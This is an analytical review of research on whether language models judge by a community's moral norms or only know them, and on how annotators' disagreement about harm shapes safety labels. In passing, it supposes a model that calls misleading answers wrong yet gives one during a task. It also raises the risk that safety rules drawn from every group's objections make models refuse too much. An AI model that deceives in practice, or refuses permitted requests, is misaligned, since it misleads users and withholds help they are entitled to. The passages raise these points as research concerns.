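
A model might learn exactly what Amharic speakers consider harmful and still use a different standard in its own verdicts, just as a villager who has rejected a local custom still knows what it forbids. So when a probe finds a community's norm in a model's activations, the model may be judging by that norm or may only have information about it.

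Most of the Beijing students called spitting on the street immoral, while most of the Western students didn't. Suppose a developer asks a model what students in Beijing think of spitting, and it correctly answers that most consider it immoral. The developer then asks whether a man who spat on the pavement did something immoral, and the model answers that he was only rude. These answers don't contradict each other, because the model can report the Beijing standard while judging the man by a different one.

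### "Immoral" in inverted commas

The British philosopher R. M. Hare had a name for the way the model uses "immoral" in its first answer. His *The Language of Morals* (1952) distinguishes two kinds of meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains. A statement is descriptive to the extent that factual conditions for using it correctly define its meaning. It is prescriptive if it entails an imperative, as "You ought to apologise" entails "Apologise". Hare thought that anyone who sincerely agrees with a prescriptive statement must want what it prescribes to be done.

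But when a community agrees on its reasons, "ought" also gains a descriptive meaning, and an outsider can use the word with only that meaning. A guest might say that one "ought" to wear a tie at a club, meaning only that the members expect it. Hare called this the inverted-commas use, after the British term for quotation marks. Lenman describes it as, in effect, a sociological claim about what people conventionally call good.

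Hare used the idea to explain the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as someone who seems to make moral judgements but is indifferent to them. He held that amoralists use moral words only in inverted commas. David Brink objected that this doesn't take the amoralist seriously enough, since a person might sincerely judge an act wrong and not care. Lenman thinks the objection is inconclusive.

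Hare's criterion is hard to apply to language models because people disagree about whether models want anything. Under a weaker criterion that avoids this dispute, a model judges by a norm if the norm affects its verdicts on acts as well as its answers about what a community thinks. This criterion does not require the model to act on its verdicts.

### Advice that departs from a known norm

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use what they know about 75 countries. They had a model write 9,261 short situations based on published country profiles. In one, a colleague in Thailand has just presented a plan with several errors, and the norm is that people avoid criticising others directly. The tested models either chose between two options (here, pointing out the errors indirectly or directly) or gave advice in their own words. Two other models then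 judged whether the advice fitted the norm. The table gives the percentage of choices and of free advice that fitted the norm.

| What the prompt stated | Llama 3.1 8B, choice | Llama, advice | Gemma 3 12B, choice | Gemma, advice | Qwen 3.5 27B, choice | Qwen, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 69.9 | 43.7 | 77.8 | 40.4 | 75.9 | 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 | 58.2 | 83.7 | 63.2 | 87.3 | 74.5 |
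| Norm | 85.6 | 76.0 | 97.8 | 77.4 | 95.3 | 82.4 |
| Country and norm | 93.4 | 92.6 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 36.0 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 44.0 | 42.9 |

Arif and colleagues conclude that models choose the right behaviour far more often than they recommend it. When the prompt gave only the country, much of that gap could come from lucky guesses. If Gemma could identify the norm in 67% of cases and guessed in the rest, it would choose correctly about 84% of the time, which matches its actual score.

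When the prompt stated the norm without naming a country, Gemma picked the matching behaviour 97.8% of the time. It almost always understood the norm, so guessing can't explain its results. But its own advice fitted the norm in only 77.4% of cases, compared with 93.1% when the prompt named the country. The models seem to follow an unfamiliar norm mainly when they can treat it as the custom of a particular place. This is close to Hare's inverted-commas use of value words, since advice about what people do in Thailand doesn't commit the adviser to the Thai norm.

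The models also have a default standard. When the prompt named no country, their advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points, so the models had information about other countries that they didn't use until the prompt named one. Some default is hard to avoid, though, when a question in English names no place.

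A false norm could override the models' knowledge even when the prompt named the country. In cases where Llama gave the right advice from the country alone, adding a false statement about local custom cut its success to 25.5%. When the researchers blocked the model's access to that statement while it generated its answer, success rose to 88.9%, which they take as evidence that the model had kept its knowledge. This recovery is unsurprising, because blocking the statement in effect restores a prompt the model had already answered correctly. Blocking it in only four of Llama's 32 layers is more informative, because success still rose to 66.0%, which indicates roughly where the false norm takes effect.

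The difference between knowing a norm and using it was clearer after further training. One version of Llama was trained on examples that named only the country, and another was also trained on examples that corrected false norms. The two did about equally well on countries included in the training when the prompt named only the country (70.4% and 70.1%). When the prompt added a false norm, the first gave the right advice in 5.7% of cases and the second in 85.4%. A test of what each version knew about the countries would not have shown this difference.

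A model can also reach a wrong verdict because it doesn't know a community's norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ, although they did better on kissing and flirting. Asking in the local survey language modestly improved their estimates.

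The opposite mistake is to credit a model with applying a local standard because its verdict happens to match that standard. *CultureForest* (2026) describes a model that correctly judged some conduct inappropriate in its cultural setting without mentioning the local norm it had been given. General business ethics led to the same conclusion. A test of such cases would give full marks to a model that never uses local norms.

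A model that knows a norm and applies it may still give it more or less weight. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, tested models on conflicts between a local norm and a personal preference, such as whether to wait for the host at an Indian dinner or start while the food is hot. Mistral 7B almost always followed the norm, even when both people involved preferred to ignore it, while Llama 3.1 8B often allowed the preference. Instruction tuning had pushed the two models in opposite directions. Neither choice is a mistake about the norm, because someone who fully accepts a rule of politeness may still think a good reason outweighs it.

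### Neurons for culture and features for language

If a model stored a community's norms separately from its language, researchers could change one without changing the other. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked in four models for neurons that store culture separately from language. They used text from six cultures, each paired with one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian.

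They first measured how often each neuron was active on Wikipedia text in each language, and divided these rates by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₆. They then calculated the entropy of the shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₆ ln p₆)

Entropy is low when one language accounts for most of a neuron's activity. If a neuron is active on 30% of Persian tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of the five other languages, Persian's share is 0.75 and each other language's share is 0.05, so the entropy is about 0.96. A neuron equally active in all six languages has an entropy of ln 6, about 1.79. The researchers classified the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific.

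They repeated the procedure with cultural material, including proverbs, statements of norms, survey answers and literature, to find culture-specific neurons. They then removed the neurons that were also specific to the associated language. The remaining neurons, which they call pure culture neurons, made up on average 56.7% of the culture-specific ones.

Namazifard and Galke tested what these neurons do by setting their activity to zero and measuring the change in perplexity. Switching off one culture's neurons raised perplexity on that culture's texts and had little effect on the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pure culture neurons accounted for about 76% of the effect. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

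This is good evidence that the neurons matter for predicting those texts, but weaker evidence that they represent culture separately from language. Wikipedia contains little poetry, slang or dialogue, so a neuron that responds to informal German could be missing from the language set and be counted as a pure culture neuron. A neuron that narrowly misses the 1% cut-off on Wikipedia text also stays in the pure culture set. A better test would compare cultures that share a language, such as those of British, Indian and Nigerian writers of English.

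The experiment also didn't measure verdicts. The cultural material included survey answers rewritten as statements, such as the German for "Family is important in my life". A neuron that helps a model predict this sentence may represent what Germans tend to say about family without affecting the model's advice about family.

Language-specific parts are easier to identify. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) applied the same entropy measure to features from sparse autoencoders. Among about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, they found 540 specific to one of fifteen languages, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by at least nine languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity mainly in that language, and activating them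 without any prompt could make the model write in that language.

Many of these features probably concern the form of a language more than its speakers' values. An automatic description of one English feature lists prepositions, filler words and patterns of dialogue. The layer results also fit Schut's evidence that models process other languages through concepts learned mainly from English. If they do, a model could answer in Persian while judging by a mostly English standard. Neither the neuron study nor the feature study tested this. Researchers could test it by switching off the Persian language features and the Persian culture neurons in turn, and asking the model about the same acts each time.

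### Verdicts when the language changes

Models give different verdicts in different languages, but this doesn't mean that they adopt the speakers' standards. In the revised version of their study of 13 models and six languages, Farid and colleagues examined the reasons that one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, gave for its moral judgements, using another model to classify the ethical theories behind them. Utilitarian reasoning, which weighs outcomes, was the most common in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, while reasoning from duties was the most common in Hindi.

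The researchers then checked whether moral values predicted the models' decisions. For translated dilemmas, they counted words associated with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Across 264,897 decisions, words about care made a favourable verdict more likely in four of the six languages. In Hindi, the strongest effects came from words about loyalty, which made a favourable verdict more likely, and words about sanctity, which made one less likely. This only partly fits research on South Asian values, but the word lists were translated from English and may miss how Hindi speakers talk about sanctity.

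The second test used dilemmas that people had written and judged in each language, along with measurements of those people's values. Care didn't predict the models' choices in any language, and none of the five values did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Farid and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions are only sparsely and inconsistently related to the communities' values. This test used far fewer dilemmas than the one with translated dilemmas, so it may have missed some real associations. Even so, the results give developers no reason to expect Hindi prompts to produce Hindi speakers' judgements.

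Changing the language of a prompt usually also changes the language in which the model reasons. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two languages separately. They translated 847 dilemmas from an English Reddit forum into Chinese, and 1,048 from a Chinese collection into English. Nine models judged the dilemmas in all four combinations of input and reasoning language, such as an English story with instructions to reason in Chinese.

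On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language a model reasoned in shifted the share of people it judged to be in the wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average. Changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.5 points. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3 points.

These averages hide many changes in individual verdicts. If a new language turns ten verdicts from "wrong" to "acceptable" and ten others the opposite way, the overall share stays the same. In seven of the nine models, changing the language of the story reversed more verdicts on the Chinese dilemmas than changing the reasoning language did. The reasoning language seems to make models consistently harsher or more lenient, while the language of the story changes which people they blame.

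To see whether the models' priorities changed too, Li and colleagues had five models rate how far each dilemma involved considerations such as care, loyalty and authority. They then estimated how strongly each consideration predicted a verdict of "wrong". The ranking of the considerations stayed similar across the language combinations, with an average correlation of 0.88. The researchers conclude that the models mostly keep the same priorities but vary in how strictly they apply them. In a probe, this would correspond to a change in the threshold but not in the direction.

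That conclusion is plausible on average but doesn't hold in every case. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English, stressing equality, and supported them in Chinese, stressing loyalty. Many verdicts can also change while a ranking of only seven considerations stays much the same.

Using Chinese also did not bring the models closer to Chinese annotators overall. On the Chinese dilemmas, the annotators' answers put the person in the wrong half the time. The models did so only about 30% of the time, and most became even more lenient when Chinese was used throughout. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues converted the annotators' multiple-choice answers into verdicts. The models' reasoning was also about a quarter as long in Chinese, and shorter reasoning tended to come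 with more lenient verdicts, so less deliberation could explain part of the shift. Bilingual people also sometimes judge more leniently in a foreign language, presumably without adopting its speakers' values.

### Testing whether a model holds a value

To show that a model holds a community's value, researchers need cases in which the community's standard and the model's usual one give different answers. The majority labels of the Beijing and Western students matched on 16 of 26 acts. Suppose a model knows the Beijing standard but judges by the Western one. On those 16 acts, a probe that tracks the model's own verdicts would look the same as one that tracks its knowledge of the Beijing standard. The other ten acts can distinguish the two probes if the researchers ask the model for both the Beijing students' verdict and its own.

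Researchers also have to show that the representation affects the verdict. They could weaken a direction that seems to represent the Beijing standard and repeat both questions about spitting. If the model still describes the students' view correctly but no longer calls the man's act immoral, the direction contributes to its judgement. If only the description changes, the direction carried information about Beijing that the verdict didn't depend on. If both change, the intervention may have removed knowledge that the verdict relied on, or damaged the model more generally. Running the same test on unrelated moral questions would help distinguish these two explanations.

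The result should hold when the prompt names no community, when the model reasons in another language, and when someone makes a false claim about local custom. If the model applies the Beijing standard only when it reasons in Chinese, the researchers can claim only that it applies the standard in that language.

People can hold a value and still give different verdicts when the facts change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed details of moral dilemmas, for instance by replacing unnamed hostages with the reader's own family. People's verdicts moved most when the change involved someone close to them, while most of the 22 models reacted most to explicit benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change their verdicts when people did. A check therefore needs the community's judgements on altered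 versions of each case, so that researchers can compare how its members and the model respond to the same change.

A model that passes all these tests might still act against its verdicts. It could call a misleading answer wrong whenever asked, but give one while carrying out a task. Hare would say that the model used "wrong" only in inverted commas, and Brink could reply that it sincerely judged the answer wrong but lacked the motive to avoid it. On either view, a developer who wants to know what the model will do has to test its conduct as well as its judgement.

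## What disagreement among people who label harm reveals

To test whether a model applies a community's standard, researchers need to know what that standard is, but members of a community rarely agree. The Beijing students, for example, split 42% to 58% over whether to call killing immoral, and a developer who records a single label loses one of these views. People who label texts for harm also disagree, and how a developer should respond depends on the reason. Someone may have made a mistake, the instructions may be unclear, or the annotators may have different values.

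### Mistakes, unclear instructions and values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement among annotators. Annotators may make mistakes, for instance by labeling a whole conversation because the user said something vile, when the instructions tell them to label only the chatbot's reply. The instructions may be unclear, as when a rule against offensive language doesn't say whether a teacher may quote a slur. Annotators who understand the task and the rule may still disagree about what is harmful. Training can reduce mistakes, and better wording can clarify the instructions, but if annotators have different values, the developer has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

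Unclear instructions and different values are hard to separate as causes of disagreement, because a developer often has to take sides to make an instruction clear. Oesterling and colleagues mention a rule that a model's outputs should encourage freedom, equality and brotherhood. If the developer adds that "equality" means equal treatment rather than equal outcomes, annotators will probably agree more often, but only because they are applying the developer's view.

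*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) adds cases in which the text contains too little information. Mara and Idris couldn't tell from the father's message alone whether he was teasing his son about a burned dinner, and no instruction could have resolved this. For disagreements over values, the paper recommends improving the instructions, as it does when instructions are unclear. That makes sense if the developer has already chosen a standard and only wants annotators to apply it.

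One way to separate the sources of disagreement is to show annotators one another's labels. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed their disagreements this way. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they thought both answers were right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. In most of the remaining cases, they still disagreed but accepted that the other reading was valid.

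Researchers usually have little more than the labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labeled each post and highlighted the words that justified their choice. When annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive", most pairs who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words. This suggests they read the post the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. But with only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, researchers can't tell whether an annotator's threshold came from their culture or was individual.

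### What a majority vote hides

Suppose that 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another. If 30% of the larger group and 90% of the smaller one call a text harmful, the total is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 24% + 18% = 42%

The majority label is "safe", although nine in ten members of the smaller group called the text harmful. Even if the whole group had done so, 44% of all raters would have called it harmful, and the label would not have changed. When 30% of the larger group call a text harmful, a unanimous smaller group can change the label to "harmful" only if it makes up more than two sevenths (about 29%) of the raters.

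Recording the percentage instead of the label would help, but it could still hide a difference between the groups. A text that 42% of each group calls harmful also has a total of 42%, though the groups don't differ. To tell the two texts apart, a developer has to keep each rater's label and know something about the raters.

The number of raters matters too. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If a developer drew five raters at random from the mixed pool in the example, the majority would call the text harmful about 35% of the time. That figure would be about 16% if all five came from the larger group and about 99% if all five came from the smaller group.

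A probe trained on majority labels would treat this text as a harmless example, which would shift the probe's direction. Models trained in the ordinary way show a similar effect. On the disputed HateXplain posts, three models matched the majority label about 70% of the time, and the researchers' changes to the later models didn't eliminate this tendency.

### Who disagrees, and by how much

Researchers need many raters for each item to find out who disagrees. Aroyo and colleagues built DICES for this purpose from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For one part, DICES-350, they recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from each of twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity. Everyone rated all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from one group having seen worse conversations.

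The researchers removed 19 of these raters for finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Removing raters who gave only one label is sensible, but it would also exclude someone who sincerely thought that all the replies were safe. The choice of statistic also matters. Latino raters agreed with one another more than any other ethnic group did by one measure, but white raters did by two others.

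Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, used a similar design for images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompts, each with an image that a model generated from it. The 637 raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, and each rated about 50 images. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, partly because the researchers had favoured images that trained safety raters disagreed on.

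The average differences between groups were small. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The corresponding probability was 0.57 for Black and white raters, the largest ethnic difference, and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age groups.

Small average differences between groups can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the group would usually call unsafe and the others safe. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, there were between 24 and 28 such images each for South Asian, Latino and Black raters, or roughly one in eighteen. The trained safety raters also missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters found harmful. Nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so their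 training, their backgrounds or both could explain this.

The size of the difference between groups also depends on the question raters are asked. The DIVE raters answered both "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?". Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) compared the two answers in *Just a strange pic*. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Group | Own view | Others' view, as predicted |
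|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

The gap between Black and white raters is 0.39 for their own views and 0.19 for their predictions of what the public will think. Between women and men, it falls from 0.21 to 0.08. The instruction "rate how harmful this is" leaves raters to choose which question to answer, so some apparent differences in values could come from the wording. The smaller gap in predictions doesn't show that the groups share values, because people who strongly disagree about an image may still make similar predictions.

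Wang and colleagues call the two scores "harm-to-self" and "harm-to-others", but these names don't quite match the questions raters were asked. A man who thinks an image would hurt women could give it a high score for "How harmful do you find this?" even if the image does him no harm. A rater could also predict that an image will upset others while considering it harmless. To learn who raters think an image harms, the researchers would have to ask them directly.

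The raters' 5,372 comments show how hard it is to tell from a label why raters disagreed. Their instructions were to concentrate on the image, but many judged the prompt too, and some wrote that a racist prompt had produced a harmless picture. For a prompt describing red paint over a sleeping man, 28 raters marked the image as violent and four marked it as not harmful. Someone who marked it as violent might have mistaken the paint for blood, feared that other viewers would, or found the scene violent anyway. Each reason calls for a different response from a developer.

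### Differences between countries

All the DICES-350 raters lived in the United States, and the DIVE raters lived there or in Britain. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets with wider coverage. They found 1,062 candidates, but only eight studies reported both the raters' demographics and some information about where they came from.

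They grouped raters into cultural zones using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which draws on international surveys to place countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. They then tested whether adding a rater's zone to a model that already included age, gender and, where available, ethnicity improved predictions of the rater's scores. It did in six of the eight datasets. Averaged over all eight, adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 4.6%. Culture measured this way has a detectable effect, but most of the variation between raters remains unexplained.

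Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items a less varied pool of raters would miss. They divided the map into four quadrants and, for each item, estimated the probability that most people in a quadrant would call it unsafe. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if there was a more than 50% chance that one particular quadrant would call it unsafe and the other three would call it safe. One example is a comment attacking the Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant found it offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did.

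About 10% of the items in most of the datasets met this criterion, and about 3% met a stricter threshold of 70% probability. The 10% figure probably includes many items on which the quadrants don't really differ, because the method accepts quadrants with as few as three raters. If two quadrants have three raters each, and every rater has an even chance of calling an item unsafe, the study's formula would count the item as culturally sensitive about 22% of the time, even though the quadrants are identical. Many quadrants had more raters than this, and most items don't divide people evenly, so chance can't account for results such as the one about the Catholic Church. Researchers could estimate the overall effect of chance by shuffling the raters among the quadrants and counting again.

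The quadrants are also so broad that, as Saakyan and colleagues point out, countries in the same one can differ greatly, for instance those in the Confucian and Orthodox European zones. The results are better evidence that annotators from a few similar countries will miss some judgements than that everyone in a quadrant shares a standard.

### Groups and individuals

Individual raters differ more than their demographic groups do. To build the dataset *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write more than 62,000 prompts that people might send to a chatbot, from harmless to plainly dangerous. They selected 150, most of them borderline. One asks which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. A hundred Americans then rated every one of the 150 for harmfulness, from 0 to 100.

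Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in the ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Race, religion and income didn't improve the predictions enough to be kept in the model as separate factors.

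A rater's own past scores were more useful than the average of all raters' scores for predicting how that rater would score other prompts. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 how one rater had scored 100 prompts, its predictions for that rater's other 50 scores were off by about 20 points on average. When they showed it the average scores of all raters instead, its predictions were off by about 25 points, hardly better than the error of about 26 points when it saw no scores at all. A written summary of the rater's values helped, but less than the rater's own scores did.

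Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found the same pattern in five datasets with 147,297 ratings, including DICES-350. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings from the text alone, from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and the rater's ID. Adding demographics to the text improved the predictions a little, and adding the ID improved them much more. Adding both gave no substantial gain over adding the ID alone.

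Demographic information didn't help with raters the model had never seen. The earlier improvement came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, whom the model could in effect identify. If only one rater was a Latina in her early forties with a college degree, that description identified her. A developer therefore can't expect to learn what a group thinks by asking a model to answer as a member of that group. Saakyan and colleagues likewise found that models didn't reliably reproduce the judgements of cultural quadrants.

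But groups can still matter, for two reasons. The first is that these figures average over many items. In the example with 30% and 90%, group membership accounts for about 24% of the variation in the labels for that one text. If only one text in 50 were like this and the groups did not differ on the rest, group membership would account for about half of 1% of the variation overall, assuming that individuals disagreed about as much on the other texts. A developer who saw the low figure and ignored the groups could give the smaller group the wrong answer on the texts that group cares about most.

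The other reason is that something other than a person's values may predict their ratings. A model given each rater's identity can learn that one person avoids the top of the scale, another calls almost everything unsafe, and a third clicks quickly without reading. Researchers could remove the effects of some of these habits by comparing how raters rank the texts instead of how high they score them. If a rater's past rankings still predicted their new ones better than other people's rankings did, that rater would differ from the others in more than where they set the threshold for harm. Even then, researchers would need the rater's reasons to know whether the difference came from values or from beliefs about the facts.

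### A separate model for each annotator

Oesterling and colleagues tried to recover annotators' standards from their labels alone. Their Annotator Policy Models describe each text by a list of features that are either present or absent, and then fit a simple model to one annotator's labels. In one version, the probability that the annotator calls a text unsafe is

p = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈₃x₄₈₃ + b)

Here each x is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the weight that the annotator seems to give that feature, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. No weight can be negative. In the model of GPT-4o's labels, "weaponry" has a weight of 1.328 and "violence" 0.261, so weaponry counts about five times as much. In the other version, a text is unsafe if it satisfies at least one of a set of rules, such as containing both "substances" and "drug consumption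 methods".

The researchers got the features by asking GPT-4o to list the words and phrases relevant to safety in texts from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and chatbot replies. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group, which left 483 features. They then used another model to label each text with the features it had, about ten on average.

They first tested the method on labels from five language models. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% on BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, and from 74% to 80% on a second dataset, so the paper's figure of above 80% holds for only some of the models. Accuracy can also be high when a model misses many unsafe texts. The rules caught between 47% and 78% of the texts the annotating models had labeled unsafe.

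A better test used annotators whose standards the researchers knew. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat anything about weapons as safe when labelling as "Alice", and anything about drugs as safe when labelling as "Bob". The fitted model for Alice relied on drug features, and the one for Bob relied on weapon features. This shows that the method can detect a large difference that the features describe well, but most differences between people are less clear-cut.

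### What the annotator models found in DICES

For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues made a new list of 54 features, including some about the conversation, such as "model: changing the subject". They fitted rules to each annotator's labels and compared those rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators had called a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. The researchers treat this as a mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers blame unclear instructions for both.

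The researchers sorted these cases into mistakes and unclear instructions themselves, after reading the rules and the conversations, and other classifications are possible. An annotator who objects to changing the subject may have understood the instructions but believe that a chatbot shouldn't leave a racist remark unchallenged, which would be a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues accept that their method can show what annotators disagree about but not why.

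They then fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replies warmly before asking whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. When the chatbot mentioned tea for a cough in another conversation, college-educated raters called the reply unsafe, while raters with no more than a high school education called it safe. For most groups, some rules also identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

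These findings show where to look for a difference between groups, but they don't establish a general one. The rule behind the example about tea has four conditions, and 54 features yield more than 316,000 possible sets of four. With only 350 conversations, some rule will often fit a handful of disagreements by chance. The researchers checked that the groups' distinctive rules applied where the groups disagreed, but apparently on the same conversations they had used to find the rules. They report no accuracy for individual human raters. Their analysis also seems to include all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. Finally, they fitted each group's rules to its majority label, which hides minority views within the group in the same way that an overall vote hides the group's view.

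### Whether the features are neutral

Oesterling and colleagues have good reasons for working from labels. Asking annotators to explain every choice is expensive, and psychologists have found that people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. Written explanations are also hard to compare. A shared list of features lets researchers compare any two annotators. The researchers want the list to record only what is present in a text, so that differences between the fitted models should show how annotators weigh the same facts, not which facts they noticed.

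This works only if the list contains the features that annotators respond to. GPT-4o selected the features as relevant to safety from a single dataset. The 483 features include weapons, weaponry, firearms and ammunition, but nothing for shame or family honour. Suppose Mara labels messages harmful when they shame someone in front of relatives. Her model can't contain that rule, so it will use whatever listed feature often appears in the same messages, perhaps "parental roles" or "emotional distress". The researchers would then attribute to her a standard she doesn't hold. They acknowledge that their results depend on features from a language model, and suggest that annotators could propose features themselves.

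Many of the features also evaluate the text, including "dishonesty", "manipulation", "oppression", "poor judgment", "ethical violations" and "harm". In the rules for one language model, "dishonesty" alone is enough to make a text unsafe. But the dishonesty labels came from a single other model, and the method used the same labels for every annotator. If two annotators disagree about whether Sally's misleading answer about the cigarettes was dishonest, they disagree about the feature itself, but the method can record only how much weight each gives to the other model's label.

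The researchers could reply that they should have chosen better features, since they recommend ones that are specific and beyond dispute. The shorter list for DICES is more concrete, but it still contains "extreme cruelty" and "non-violent unethical behavior", and the Millennial rule about the flat-Earth conversation depends on whether the chatbot was "kind". To replace these terms with neutral descriptions, the researchers would have to assume that thick concepts can be separated into a description and an evaluation, which inseparabilists deny. If the inseparabilists are right, the researchers could not remove the evaluative words, which already contain somebody's judgements, without leaving out some of what annotators respond to.

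Forbidding negative weights causes another problem because context can make a text safer. Oesterling and colleagues argue that texts are unsafe because of what they contain, and they want to avoid absurd rules, such as one that calls a text safe because it mentions food. But an annotator may object to a slur unless a teacher is quoting it, which is the researchers' own example of an unclear rule. In the weighted version, "education" can't lower the score, so the rules can express the exception only if the list has a feature for the opposite case, such as using a slur to insult someone.

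The design can also only make the model flag more text, not less. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that the model flags whatever any of these groups finds harmful. That would catch the text that 90% of the smaller group objected to. But if the smaller group found a text harmless and the majority didn't, adding rules wouldn't make the model accept it. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with whoever finds an item unsafe could lead models to refuse too much.

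Annotator Policy Models could still reduce the work of asking people for their reasons. The rules identify a few conversations on which two annotators seem to apply different standards, and researchers could interview the annotators about only those. If an annotator objected to the question about Mount Everest, the researchers could show them a version in which the chatbot corrects the user before asking the same question. If the annotator now accepts the reply, the missing correction was probably the problem. If not, the researchers could ask what else is wrong with it and add the answer to the list of features.

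## Whose concept should set the standard

A developer can learn from interviews what each annotator objects to, but not whose objections the model should follow. A developer who reports that a model "represents harm correctly" has already chosen a standard for everyone the model serves. The main argument against using one community's labels as that standard has three premises.

1. A check built from labels shows only that a model conforms to the standard those labels set.
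2. For some value terms, communities' standards differ.
3. A community's standard doesn't bind other communities merely because a developer used it first.

A check built from one community's labels can't by itself show that a model represents values correctly for every community. The check might still suit everyone, but the developer would need further evidence or reasons to show that it does.

### Objections to the premises

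A critic of premise 1 could say that labels are evidence about harm and don't define it. A thermometer calibrated in one laboratory also measures temperature elsewhere. A probe can even be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because annotators' random errors tend to cancel out. But we know that thermometers work elsewhere because different kinds of instruments agree with them, and nobody has an instrument for harm that doesn't depend on human judgement. When a probe disagrees with a label, someone must decide which is wrong, and that person also applies a standard. Premise 1 may even overstate what the check can show, since any finite set of labels fits more than one standard.

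The usual objection to premise 2 is that people can apply a moral word to different acts and still share the concept, as Moral Twin Earth suggests. Even if so, the premise is about which acts people apply the word to. A check that treats spitting on the street as not immoral gives a verdict that most of the Beijing students would reject, whether or not they share a concept of immorality with students in Vancouver. The objection does narrow the premise. If two communities stop disagreeing once someone supplies a missing fact, the developer needs to correct the factual error rather than add a second standard.

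Conventions seem to be an exception to premise 3, since they often bind people because somebody got there first. Much of the world's railway track has the width that George Stephenson used for early English lines, and a new railway has good reason to copy it. A common standard would also make AI models easier to predict. But a railway gains much more from matching its neighbours' width than from using any particular width. Applying the same standard everywhere doesn't help a woman whose clothes a model classifies as indecent by the standard of a distant town. A moral realist, who thinks moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone believes, might add that the first community could be right. That is possible, but then the reason to use its standard is that it is right, and the developer has to argue for that separately.

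### Two test cases

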